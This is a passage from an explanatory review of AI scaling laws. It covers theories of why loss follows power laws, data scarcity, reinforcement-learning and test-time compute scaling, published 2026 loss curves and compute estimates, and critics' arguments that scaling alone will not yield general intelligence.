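| IFEval | Instructions a program can check | 83% | Mostly stable, some early rise |
| BBH | Difficult reasoning puzzles | 70% | Stable |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder academic questions | 56% | Stable |
| MATH Level 5 | Hardest competition problems | 54% | Kept rising |
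| MUSR | Reasoning about long stories | 54% | Stable |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% | Stable |

To see whether the boundaries lasted, Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard models into four periods, the last ending in March 2025, then fitted a curve to each period and checked it against the next. On the four stable tests, the share of new models under the old boundary was within two percentage points of the intended 98 per cent. That is a loose standard, because the share can't exceed 100 per cent, and a share of 96 per cent would mean twice as many models above the boundary as intended. On average, the S-shaped curve was off by 2.2 points and a fixed score that ignored compute was off by 3.6.

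The later models are a stronger test because they include new families such as Qwen3 and Gemma 3. The old boundaries held for nearly all of them except on mathematics, where the boundary rose mainly among models with the most compute.

The effect of parameters differed just as sharply between subjects. A separate fit estimated the best score a model with 13 billion parameters could reach. Over the period covered by the data, that score rose from 3 to 94 per cent on MATH Level 5 and from 15 to 52 per cent on MMLU-Pro. Training such a small model could still take a lot of compute. With 36 trillion tokens, it would take about 2.8 × 10^24 operations, nearly five times as many as Chinchilla. Still, better data and post-training evidently improved mathematics far more than academic knowledge, where larger models kept a clear lead.

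The same pattern appears in models that have only been pre-trained. They were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but well below it on mathematics and instruction-following. Pre-training compute is therefore a fairly good guide to how much knowledge a model can hold, but a poor guide to its performance in mathematics a year later. Leaked test questions might explain some of the rise in mathematics scores. The group compared 90 models' scores on a 2025 competition with their scores on older problems and found no clear sign of leakage, though a modest effect remains possible.

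These boundaries describe what developers have achieved, but they don't isolate the effect of compute, because models with large budgets tend to come from well-funded teams with better data. The formula also cannot slope downwards, so it would miss inverse scaling. In the tests between periods, the group compared old and new models only where their compute overlapped. The results show that a boundary can last for a year or two at a given budget, but they provide little evidence about a model with a hundred times more compute than any in the sample.

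### Why does loss follow a power law?

A theory of why loss falls as it does might help with such a model. The three main candidates differ on what happens to rare cases.

The geometric theory starts from the fact that real data vary in fewer ways than their raw size suggests. A portrait may contain a million pixels, but most of the differences between portraits come from a limited number of things such as lighting, angle and expression. The number of independent directions in which data vary is their intrinsic dimension, d. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, proposed that a network with N parameters divides this space into roughly N regions and fits a simple approximation in each. The regions have width N^(−1/d). A flat approximation to a smooth curve is off by an amount proportional to the width squared, and squaring that error to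 get the loss gives

loss ∝ N^(−4/d)

With d = 40, the exponent is 0.1, and halving the width of the regions takes 2^40 (about a trillion) times as many regions.

Bahri, Dyer and colleagues extended the argument to training data in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021), reasoning that with more examples, a new input lies closer to one the model has seen. They tested this by training networks to copy other networks whose input dimension, d, they controlled, and the exponents for data were close to 4/d. The match was less clear for ordinary image classifiers.

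On this theory, performance on rare cases improves gradually. If one region of the space has a thousandth as many examples as another, and d is 40, its error is about twice as large (1,000^0.1). The proofs by Bahri and colleagues assume that the test data come from the same space as the training data, so they don't cover inputs from outside it.

The second theory treats learning as acquiring many separate skills. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) call these skills quanta and assume that a model either has one or doesn't. They also assume that the kth most useful skill is needed with a frequency proportional to k^−(α+1), and that a model learns skills in order of frequency. After the model has learned n skills, the remaining reducible loss is then proportional to n^−α. A network with ten times the parameters has room for ten times the skills,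 so this loss falls as N^−α, where N is the number of parameters. The model learns each skill suddenly, but there are so many skills that its average loss appears to fall smoothly.

They built an artificial dataset of 500 small tasks with these frequencies. As the theory predicts, networks learned each task abruptly while the average loss followed a power law. On real language, however, the Pythia models' loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes instead of dropping once. Michaud and colleagues explain that most tokens draw on several skills. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites newer work in which splitting the loss by groups of examples revealed breakthroughs that were not visible in the average.

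Rare skills are harder to learn under this account than under the geometric theory, because a model needs a minimum number of examples to learn a skill. If the minimum is 1,000 and a skill comes up once in a billion tokens, the model does not start to learn it until the training set reaches a trillion tokens. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) notes that repeated passes over the same text add no new rare skills. Increasing the model's size does not help it learn a skill that never comes up in training.

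That last implication may be too pessimistic. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticises the theory for treating skills as independent and mostly ignoring how they combine. A model that combines known skills can handle some cases it has never seen. The theory also underestimates the exponent for data. It predicts α/(α + 1), where α is the exponent for parameters. The corrected Chinchilla value of α is 0.348, which gives 0.26, but the corrected exponent for data is 0.37. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory usually underestimates the exponent for training steps too.

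*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) offers a third explanation, based on crowding. A language model of width m represents each token as a list of m numbers, which allows only m directions at right angles to one another. The model has to represent many more words and concepts than that. This is possible if their directions overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. The typical overlap is about 1/√m, so the squared error from concepts interfering with one another is proportional to 1/m.

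In a small artificial model, this result held for a wide range of concept frequencies. When the researchers suppressed superposition, the model kept only the most frequent concepts, much as in the skills theory. They then examined four families of real language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell in proportion to width to the power −0.91, close to the predicted −1. However, the theory covers only how models store concepts, not the processing between input and output, and it does not explain the effect of more data.

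Under superposition, a model represents rare concepts from early on, without having to reach a threshold, but the representations are blurred. In a model of width m, about m²/2 of the most frequent concepts can be represented almost at right angles to one another (some 8 million for a width of 4,096), while rarer ones overlap more. Widening the model reduces this overlap slowly, and in the Chinchilla models, doubling the width took about 5.7 times the parameters. As in the other theories, scaling does not help with a concept absent from the training data.

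All three theories can explain a smooth power law, so a developer can't tell from the loss curve which of them is right. If a model fails on a rare case, the curve doesn't show whether the model needs a few more examples, a thousand more or a wider network.

### Do the laws imply a limit?

In *The wall confronting large language models*, Coveney and Succi (2025) argue from the scaling exponents that scaling cannot make language models reliable enough for science. They treat loss as similar to the error of a computer simulation, which scientists reduce by using more computation, and they assume that the exponents are at most about 0.1, as in the 2020 scaling laws. At an exponent of 0.1, cutting the error tenfold would take 10^(1/0.1), or ten billion, times the resources. At 0.05, the exponent for compute, it would take 10^20 times. Monte Carlo simulation, a random-sampling method that scientists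 already consider slow, needs only a hundred times the resources for the same reduction.

They also argue that the slow improvement comes from the way the models learn. Networks learn by turning simple random inputs into outputs with more extreme values, and averages of such values settle slowly. Any large dataset also contains chance correlations, which multiply as it grows. They conclude that scaling alone can't overcome the slow improvement.

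The arithmetic is correct, but the first premise is weak because much of the loss is not error. A better model can reduce only the part above the floor in the Chinchilla law. With the corrected constants, reducing that part tenfold takes about 750 times the parameters and 540 times the tokens, or about 400,000 times the compute, which is still a very large increase but far below 10^20.

Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026), in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, reply that the floor makes matters worse. They define a running exponent, which measures how fast the total loss falls at a given scale:

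running exponent = α × (loss above the floor ÷ total loss)

As a model grows, the loss above the floor becomes a smaller share of the total, and the running exponent shrinks towards zero. With the corrected constants, only about 8 per cent of Chinchilla's loss is above the floor and α is 1/3, so the running exponent is under 0.03. But a model that predicted text as well as possible would have a running exponent of zero, so the measure can't be used to tell whether a model has stalled or has little left to learn.

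The proposed causes also lack direct evidence. Coveney and Succi show that networks can produce extreme values, but they don't measure how much this affects the exponents. Chance correlations in one body of text should not recur in fresh text, and scaling laws measure loss on fresh text, where it keeps falling. Coveney and Succi also call loss a "pseudo-metric" of quality, accept that no exponent has yet turned negative, and leave reasoning models out of their analysis. Their argument is best read as a bound on the resources needed to lower pre-training loss. The mathematics scores in Zhang's data show that it doesn't carry over to what a model can do after other kinds of training.

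Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, makes a different argument, about information that is missing from the prompt. A task has an input X, a correct output Y and some context that bears on Y but is absent from X. The model sees only X. By a standard theorem of information theory, processing X can't add information about Y, so no model can do better than the ceiling

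R* = 1 − H(Y|X) / H(Y)

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output before seeing the input, and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Suppose an assistant must quote a price in one of eight equally likely currencies, which is 3 bits of uncertainty. The customer's message narrows the choice to two equally likely currencies, leaving 1 bit. The ceiling R* is then two thirds, but this is not a success rate, because even the best possible guess is right only half the time.

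If the assistant can look up the customer's country, the ceiling rises to 1. Majumdar calls this kind of gap resolvable and distinguishes it from a subjective gap, which remains when the right answer depends on taste. Arithmetic, formal proofs and fully specified programs have no gap, so the theorem sets no limit below perfection for them at any model size. Where there is a gap, a person who saw only the prompt would face the same ceiling.

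As evidence, Majumdar compares public benchmarks. On mathematics tests where the top models have similar scores, those scores are near full marks, while on most writing tests the top models have similar scores well below full marks. This fits the theory, but the scores might also be similar because companies train the models in similar ways, and the people or programs that grade writing have limits.

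A second part of the argument is that errors compound over the tokens of a long answer, as they do over the steps of a long task. If each token has at least a probability ε of introducing a fatal error, the probability that an answer of L tokens is acceptable is at most e^(−εL). The proof assumes that later tokens never undo an error, which is untrue of a model that corrects its mistakes. It also takes ε as given, so scale could still help considerably by reducing ε.

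*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) goes further, arguing that five failings, including hallucination and degraded reasoning, persist however large a model gets. Part of the case rests on computability theory, which can show that every system of a certain kind answers at least one question wrongly. Majumdar objects that such proofs don't show how often failures occur. The proof would hold even if a model met such a question only once in a billion requests, and that model would still be reliable enough for almost any use.

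## What has driven progress as training data and budgets tighten?

In November 2024 The Information, Bloomberg and Reuters reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were getting disappointing results from their largest training runs. Tech Brew's *Top AI models may have hit a wall* summarised the reported causes: the companies had used nearly all the available human-written text, improvements were too small to justify rising costs, and energy shortages had set back training. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that gains from scaling up pre-training had levelled off. Sophie Lebrecht of the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, also saw "saturated performance" in pre-training but expected plenty of room for improvement in post-training.

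None of these reports compared a measured loss with a scaling law's forecast. Lebrecht's expectation about post-training was right, and the contrast was clear in OpenAI's next large model.

### What GPT-4.5 showed

In February 2025, OpenAI released Orion, its largest model at the time, as GPT-4.5. By OpenAI's figures, it answered 62.5 per cent of SimpleQA's obscure factual questions correctly, against 38.2 per cent for GPT-4o. On problems from a mathematics competition, it scored 36.7 per cent against GPT-4o's 9.3, but o3-mini, a far cheaper reasoning model, scored 87.3. GPT-4.5 cost developers 30 times as much per input token as GPT-4o, and OpenAI withdrew it from its developer service within months.

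Later data help to separate the effect of pre-training from that of reasoning. In November 2026, OpenAI published its models' pre-training loss on a fixed sample of its own code. Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling laws paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, responded for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) by comparing loss with an index of overall capability. A Japanese summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), lists these figures.

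| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher. The reasoning model o1 had the same loss as GPT-4o but scored 15.5 points higher, and o3 scored 22 points higher. Pre-training a larger model raised scores, but reinforcement learning and longer answers raised them more, and at a lower price. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) also improved with nearly equal losses, with index scores of 130, 133 and 140.

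GPT-4.5 was disappointing mainly because customers could already buy a smaller model, trained to reason, that did better on the problems they cared about most.

### How much text is left?

In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that usable public text written by people amounts to about 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to have used all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032 if training sets kept growing at the same rate.

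The formula for training compute, 6 × N × D, gives a rough check on those dates. If a developer trains on r tokens per parameter, N equals D/r, and so

compute = 6D²/r

The amount of text needed rises with the square root of compute, so four times the compute needs only twice the text. It also depends heavily on r, the number of training tokens per parameter. Chinchilla used 20, but the best ratio is higher for sparse models, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Many recent models are sparse. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of commercial models on the forum LessWrong, has used 60 and 120 tokens per active parameter. The table compares the compute at which a single pass would use all 300 trillion tokens with the highest published compute estimate for any model. That estimate is about 9.4 × 10^26 operations for GPT-6 Astra, which Our World in Data takes from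 Epoch AI's database.

| Tokens per parameter | Compute that uses the whole stock | Multiple of GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.7 × 10^28 | 29 |
| 60 | 9.0 × 10^27 | 10 |
| 120 | 4.5 × 10^27 | 5 |

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, developers would use up the stock of public human-written text in one to two more years. They would run out sooner if they trained small models on more text per parameter than is compute-optimal, and later if they could also use private documents, transcribed video or model-generated text.

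### Repeating and rewriting text

A developer who runs out of new text can train on the old text again. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues measured the value of repetition in 2023 with about 400 training runs, using models of up to 9 billion parameters. They found that repeated data lose value gradually:

effective data = U × [1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−R/15.4))]

U is the amount of unique text and R is the number of repeats after the first pass. The formula gives these values:

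| Passes over the text | Worth this many times the unique text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 10.6 |
| 40 | 15.2 |
| no limit | 16.4 |

Training on the same text four times is nearly as good as training once on four times as much text, but going from 16 passes to 40 takes two and a half times the compute and increases effective data by less than half. In *model size scaling in 2023 2031*, Nesov estimates that a frontier model will have about a quarter of the text it needs in 2028 and a fifteenth in 2031. By the formula, a little over four passes would make up the 2028 shortfall with almost no loss, while the 2031 shortfall would take about 38 passes, close to the limit of what repetition can provide. These figures extrapolate a long way from models of 9 billion parameters, and larger models may memorise repeated text sooner.

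*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), by Konwoo Kim, Suhas Kotha and colleagues, examines how to train models when data is scarce but compute is almost unlimited. The researchers used only 200 million tokens. With the usual training method, adding passes over the data and parameters eventually made their models worse through overfitting. When they penalised large parameter values about 30 times more strongly than is standard, loss kept falling as the models grew. Training several models separately and averaging their predictions lowered the loss further. The researchers estimated that, with all these changes, a developer could match the standard method using about a fifth of the data.

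Running an average of several large models takes a lot of compute, so the group also tried distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. A model an eighth of the size kept 83 per cent of the benefit of averaging. These results suggest that the exponent for data in the Chinchilla law reflects how developers train when text is plentiful, and that they can make up for scarce text by using more compute. But 200 million tokens is less than a millionth of the estimated stock, and the group could only extrapolate the reduction in data needed to larger training sets.

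Synthetic data, text written by a model, could stretch the supply further. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that when each generation of models learned only from the output of the last, rare cases disappeared first and the text eventually degenerated. But developers can keep the original text and add synthetic text to it. Feiyang Kang and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models and found that training on rephrased web text alone was no faster than training on ordinary web text. With a large training set, a mixture of one third rephrased and two thirds ordinary text reached the same loss five to ten times faster.

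Rephrasing a page adds no facts to it. In mathematics and programming, however, a developer can have a model attempt new problems and keep only the solutions that pass a check. Those solutions can teach a later model something the original text did not contain. Legal advice and management decisions cannot be checked as easily.

The hardest data to find may therefore be examples of work rather than text. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that such shortages will slow progress but not stop it from accelerating. Most of this argument can't be tested on present evidence because it concerns future learning methods.

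### Reinforcement learning and its ceiling

Reinforcement learning needs problems with a way to score the answers rather than a large body of text to copy. Its scaling curve also has a different shape. Devvrit Khatri, Lovish Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of processor time to measure it. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of held-out problems a model solves:

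score = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the score before reinforcement learning, A is the ceiling, C is the compute spent on this stage, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its gains, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. Suppose B is 1 and a model starts at 20 per cent, has a ceiling of 60 per cent and has made half its gains after 1,000 hours. It scores 40 per cent after 1,000 hours, 56 per cent after 10,000 and 59.6 per cent after 100,000. The second tenfold increase in compute adds about a fifth as many points as the first.

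Khatri's group extrapolated the curve from the early part of a run and correctly predicted the run's score at 100,000 hours. They also found that training methods have different ceilings, while many smaller choices affect only how quickly a model reaches its ceiling. Pre-training still mattered, as a much larger sparse model had a far higher ceiling than one with 8 billion parameters and passed the smaller model's final score with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

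Toby Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) estimates how much compute these gains require. OpenAI's charts for o1 plot its accuracy on a mathematics competition against the logarithm of compute. Using 100 times more compute to answer questions raised accuracy from about 20 to 80 per cent, while using 100 times more for reinforcement learning raised it from about 33 to 66 per cent. Accuracy rises about half as steeply with reinforcement learning, so it takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times more compute per answer. Ord estimated that a gain as large as the step from one GPT generation to the next would take about a million times more reinforcement learning.

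Such increases were feasible at first because reinforcement learning used so little compute. If it takes 1 per cent of the training budget, multiplying it by ten raises the total by 9 per cent. If it takes half, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (May 2025) warned that progress might slow once reinforcement learning had scaled up to use the available compute.

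Ord's figures come from a few charts for one early model and assume that the method stays the same. Khatri's results suggest that a better method or a larger base model can raise the performance ceiling. But with any given method and base model, the returns from reinforcement learning diminish steeply as performance nears that ceiling.

### Longer answers and cheaper ones

Developers pay for training once but for test-time compute with every answer. Test-time compute is therefore convenient for getting a very good answer to an important question, but expensive for improving every answer. For a company with a billion users, doubling the length of each answer may cost more than training a new model. The returns also diminish. For example, o3 used 172 times as much compute to score 12 more points on ARC-AGI.

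Falling prices have made long answers more practical. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. According to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, no other transformative technology has become cheaper so quickly. Scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold fall, compared with about 47-fold at the average rate.

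These figures measure how quickly an existing level of performance gets cheaper, not how much it costs to reach a new one. A company could face steeply diminishing returns at the frontier while the price of last year's performance fell sharply. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that running costs have fallen mostly because developers distil ever better frontier models into small ones, which would mean that cheap models depend on earlier spending to train expensive ones.

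Better hardware and software also contribute. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### Better data or better algorithms?

Researchers often call progress that compute can't explain "algorithmic progress". A widely used estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI is that developers need about three times less pre-training compute each year to reach the same performance, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 64 times. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some assumptions could change such estimates nearly tenfold, and that most of the gain might come from better data. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues the same from experience in the field. It identifies few recent algorithmic changes with a massive impact, chiefly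 reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and notes that even this depends on having the right problems.

In 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, tried to measure how much training recipes and data had each contributed to progress. Their study, Dwarkesh Podcast's *pretraining progress is mostly data*, used one public recipe (including the architecture, training algorithm and settings) and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models on all 49 combinations and tested them on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks. They could not compare losses because the models had learned from different texts.

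The measure of progress here is a compute multiplier. If an old approach needs 12 units of compute to reach a score that a new one reaches with 1, the multiplier is 12. At 10^19 operations, changing from 2019 data to 2025 data gave a multiplier of 12.0, and changing the recipe gave one of 3.7. The 2019 data consisted of about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The 2025 data draws on the whole web, and its makers used a classifier trained to predict which pages would improve a model.

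Patel and Han report that changing both the data and the recipe yields a joint gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years, which is only slightly more than the new data achieved alone. If the two gains multiplied, changing both would be worth 44 times the compute. They describe the gains as mostly independent because adding a data effect to a recipe effect explains 88 per cent of the variation in scores. But that figure is based on test points, which are a different unit from savings in compute, and most of these 49 combinations had only one training run.

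The study's main weakness is its small scale. Chinchilla used nearly 60,000 times as much compute as the largest of these models. Patel and Han point out that many innovations keep very large training runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory, and these have little value in a small run. Small models may also benefit more from careful filtering, because they have less capacity to waste on poor text. Both effects would make data look more important than it is for a frontier model. The joint gain of 1.57 times a year is also well below Ho's estimate of three times a year.

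Most of the improvement came from choosing better pages from the same web, which can't relieve the data constraint indefinitely because a developer can only filter a fixed collection so far. Patel later sounded more optimistic in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), which credits the gains to both better filtering and better synthetic data and argues that AI systems could automate this work. But the study that found the improvement did not examine synthetic data, so it can't show that synthetic text will replace filtering as a source of gains.

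### The AI100 judgement and the new loss curves

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) is a Stanford project that asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reproduces the twelve conclusions that the third panel published on 10 November 2026. In the first, the panel credits scaling with the chief advances of the past five years but adds that it is "running into data and compute constraints", which shift the frontier towards reasoning and test-time compute. *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the panel finds new high-quality data scarce and frontier training too expensive, and expects the next phase to be driven by smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

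In its twelfth conclusion, the panel called the pace of AI progress over the past five years unprecedented and expected as many surprises in the next five if that pace continued. It did not conclude that progress was slowing. It also predicted that its report would be out of date by the time anyone read it. New evidence on pre-training arrived twelve days later.

On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's pre-training losses since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He wanted developers to agree on shared limits based partly on loss. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen below 0.8. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

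In an analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the data, which come from inside a closed laboratory, as support for the title's claim. Anthropic's loss curve also falls. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 机器之心, reports that Kaplan's charts include three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, and that the November model has a much lower loss and a much higher capability score than Claude Fable 5.2.

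This is strong evidence against the view that pre-training has stopped improving. It does not show that returns to scale have stopped diminishing, because the charts plot loss against time rather than compute. A rough calculation suggests that compute alone did not cause the acceleration. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, put GPT-4.5's pre-training compute at about ten times GPT-4's. That increase lowered the loss from about 0.91 to 0.876. At the same rate of improvement per tenfold increase, reaching 0.80 would take about 170 times more compute (90 to 420 times, given rounding in the published losses), and even more if the curve flattened. At fivefold growth a year, compute would have risen only about 17-fold between GPT-4.5's release and November 2026.

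Better data and methods probably explain much of the difference. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR researcher who thinks gains in compute efficiency are a very large part of the recent acceleration. The test set, which consists of OpenAI's own code, may also have contributed. Newer models may have trained on more similar text, which would lower their loss on this code more than on ordinary prose.

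This loss does not capture the gains from reinforcement learning. It can also change when a developer alters the training mix or the test format, as Kaplan's article points out. Each company measures it on different code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the curves but not their heights.

### How large are the models of 2026?

Most leading companies keep both training compute and parameter counts private. The average score on an index of developers' transparency has fallen from 58 to 40, according to a Fudan University commentary on Stanford's 2026 AI Index. About half of the notable models in Epoch AI's database, including many of the newest, have no compute figure.

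When a company doesn't report how much computation a training run used, outsiders can estimate it by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the length of the run and the share of their capacity in use. *my picture of the present in ai* gives an example for Claude Mythos that relies entirely on guesses about a private data centre. It supposes that 200,000 chips, each performing 2 × 10^15 operations a second, run for three months at 40 per cent of capacity, which comes to about 1.3 × 10^27 operations.

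| Model | Training compute (operations) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI's estimate |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.4 × 10^26 | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Claude Mythos | about 10^27 | Outside guess |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | under 10^26 | Anthropic's statement |

The last row surprised many observers. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations each, and many took far less. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) says the figure includes reinforcement learning. Nesov replied there that "most" leaves room for Mythos and Fable to have used more. Nesov had earlier guessed 3 × 10^26 for the Claude Opus 4 series, and lowered an estimate of the models' active parameters from 650 billion to 450 billion. Even a well-informed outsider can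 evidently be wrong about compute by a factor of three or more.

If the estimate for GPT-6 Astra is roughly right, Anthropic advanced the frontier with models that used at most about a ninth as much compute. But the figure for one training run excludes the compute used for earlier experiments and for any larger model that helped to train the new one. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that companies use a great deal of compute on these experiments to find the best recipe before a long run. It also notes that xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

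### Has pre-training scale stopped paying?

Pre-training scale has become one of several sources of progress, and increasing it still improves models. Gains from it were slow from 2023 to 2025, and in May 2025 Redwood Research still listed as an open question whether the returns were "really mostly dead". This may be partly because companies barely increased scale. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* estimates that models notably larger than the original GPT-4, and otherwise built with up-to-date methods, appeared only in late 2025. In the meantime, reinforcement learning offered larger gains for less money, and small models were cheaper to serve.

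Pre-training is still needed alongside the other inputs. In Khatri's experiments, a larger base model had a higher performance ceiling under reinforcement learning, and distillation needs a strong model to copy. If a company stopped improving its base models, the gains from its later stages of training would probably level off sooner.

Budgets have not yet tightened in the way the AI100 panel's conclusion suggests. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and that the capacity of newly sold AI chips doubles every nine months. Growth in compute may slow soon, though. Epoch AI's *longest training run* attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs, and predicts that overall growth will slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer and companies don't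 compensate with more chips. Redwood Research expected growth to slow by around 2029, as investment or chip factories reached their limits.

OpenAI and Anthropic have published losses without the parameter counts, token counts and compute behind each one, so nobody outside the companies can say how much of the 2026 fall in loss came from larger models, more compute, better text or better methods.

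## Why do critics say that scaling alone will not yield general intelligence?

OpenAI's loss curve shows that pre-training still improves models, but it does not settle whether scaling alone will produce general intelligence. Most prominent critics accept that larger models get better, but argue that they lack something more data and parameters can't supply. The critics disagree about what is missing. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, for example, thinks models need symbolic rules, while Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks they need to learn from experience and expects symbolic rules to make things worse.

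### What "general intelligence" and "alone" mean

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected about 70 expert definitions of intelligence, and no two quite agreed, as Brock (2026) recounts in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*. In the dispute about scaling, the main division is between definitions based on what a system can do and those based on how quickly it can master something new. Surveys of AI researchers have used a demanding version of the first kind, in which machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A model that had studied every existing job in advance might meet that standard and still be slow to learn a newly invented job.

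LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, uses the term "advanced machine intelligence" (AMI) instead of "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he says AMI requires a model of the world learned from sensory input, lasting memory, planning, reasoning, and safety by design.

The word "alone" is also ambiguous. Strictly, it rules out any change to the architecture or training method, but many people use it more loosely to mean progress without a new discovery. AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* (2019), a list of published arguments, takes "current methods" to be known techniques that involve no "qualitatively new ideas". OpenAI's o3 owed its high ARC-AGI score to reinforcement learning and long reasoning. This supports the critics in the strict sense,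 because pre-training at larger scale had not been enough, but counts against them in the loose sense, because reinforcement learning was decades old.

### The scaling hypothesis and the Bitter Lesson

Gwern made the best-known case for scale in the 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*. The strong version of the hypothesis is that once researchers have an architecture that scales and suits many kinds of data, training ever larger networks on enough varied material will produce ever more sophisticated behaviour. Gwern argues that a language model trained to predict text first learns which letters and words are common, then grammar. After that, it can improve its predictions only by learning harder things, such as which characters in a story are dead or whether a sum is right. In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the example of a model that has to follow the plot of a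 detective novel to predict the murderer's name well when it appears on the last page.

This is a good reason to expect a near-perfect predictor of text to understand a great deal, but it does not show how much data or compute such a predictor would need. Working out a murderer's identity from the clues helps predict very few tokens, so it barely changes the average loss.

Both sides of the debate also cite Sutton's 2019 essay. *The Bitter Lesson* argues that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods built on human expertise, and that researchers have repeatedly been slow to accept this. In chess, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion through massive search. In Go, AlphaGo Zero trained only by playing itself and surpassed a version that had learned from human games. General methods also prevailed in speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton names search and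 learning as the two methods that scale with computation.

Supporters of scaling take the lesson of Richard Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" to be that a simple network with enough compute will beat clever designs, but the essay also says that researchers should build systems that can make discoveries rather than systems that contain what people have discovered. Language models learn from trillions of words of human knowledge, and Sutton said in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that it was an open question whether they were an example of the lesson. They use enormous computation, but systems that gather their own data may overtake them, as AlphaGo Zero overtook its predecessor.

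The essay's examples can't settle which of these readings is right, because they compare general methods with hand-built ones, and the present dispute is largely between general methods. The essay also doesn't imply that new ideas are unnecessary, since someone had to invent the transformer before anyone could scale it.

### Marcus: networks need symbolic structure

Marcus argues that neural networks handle new cases well when those cases are close to the training examples (interpolation) and badly when they are not (extrapolation). In *Lessons from Gary Marcus*, Buteau traces this distinction to a 2018 paper. In Marcus's view, general intelligence requires extrapolation because unfamiliar cases keep arising. Symbolic programs can extrapolate because a rule such as "output whatever you are given" applies to every input. Marcus concludes that a general intelligence must combine neural networks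 with explicit symbols and rules, an approach known as neurosymbolic AI.

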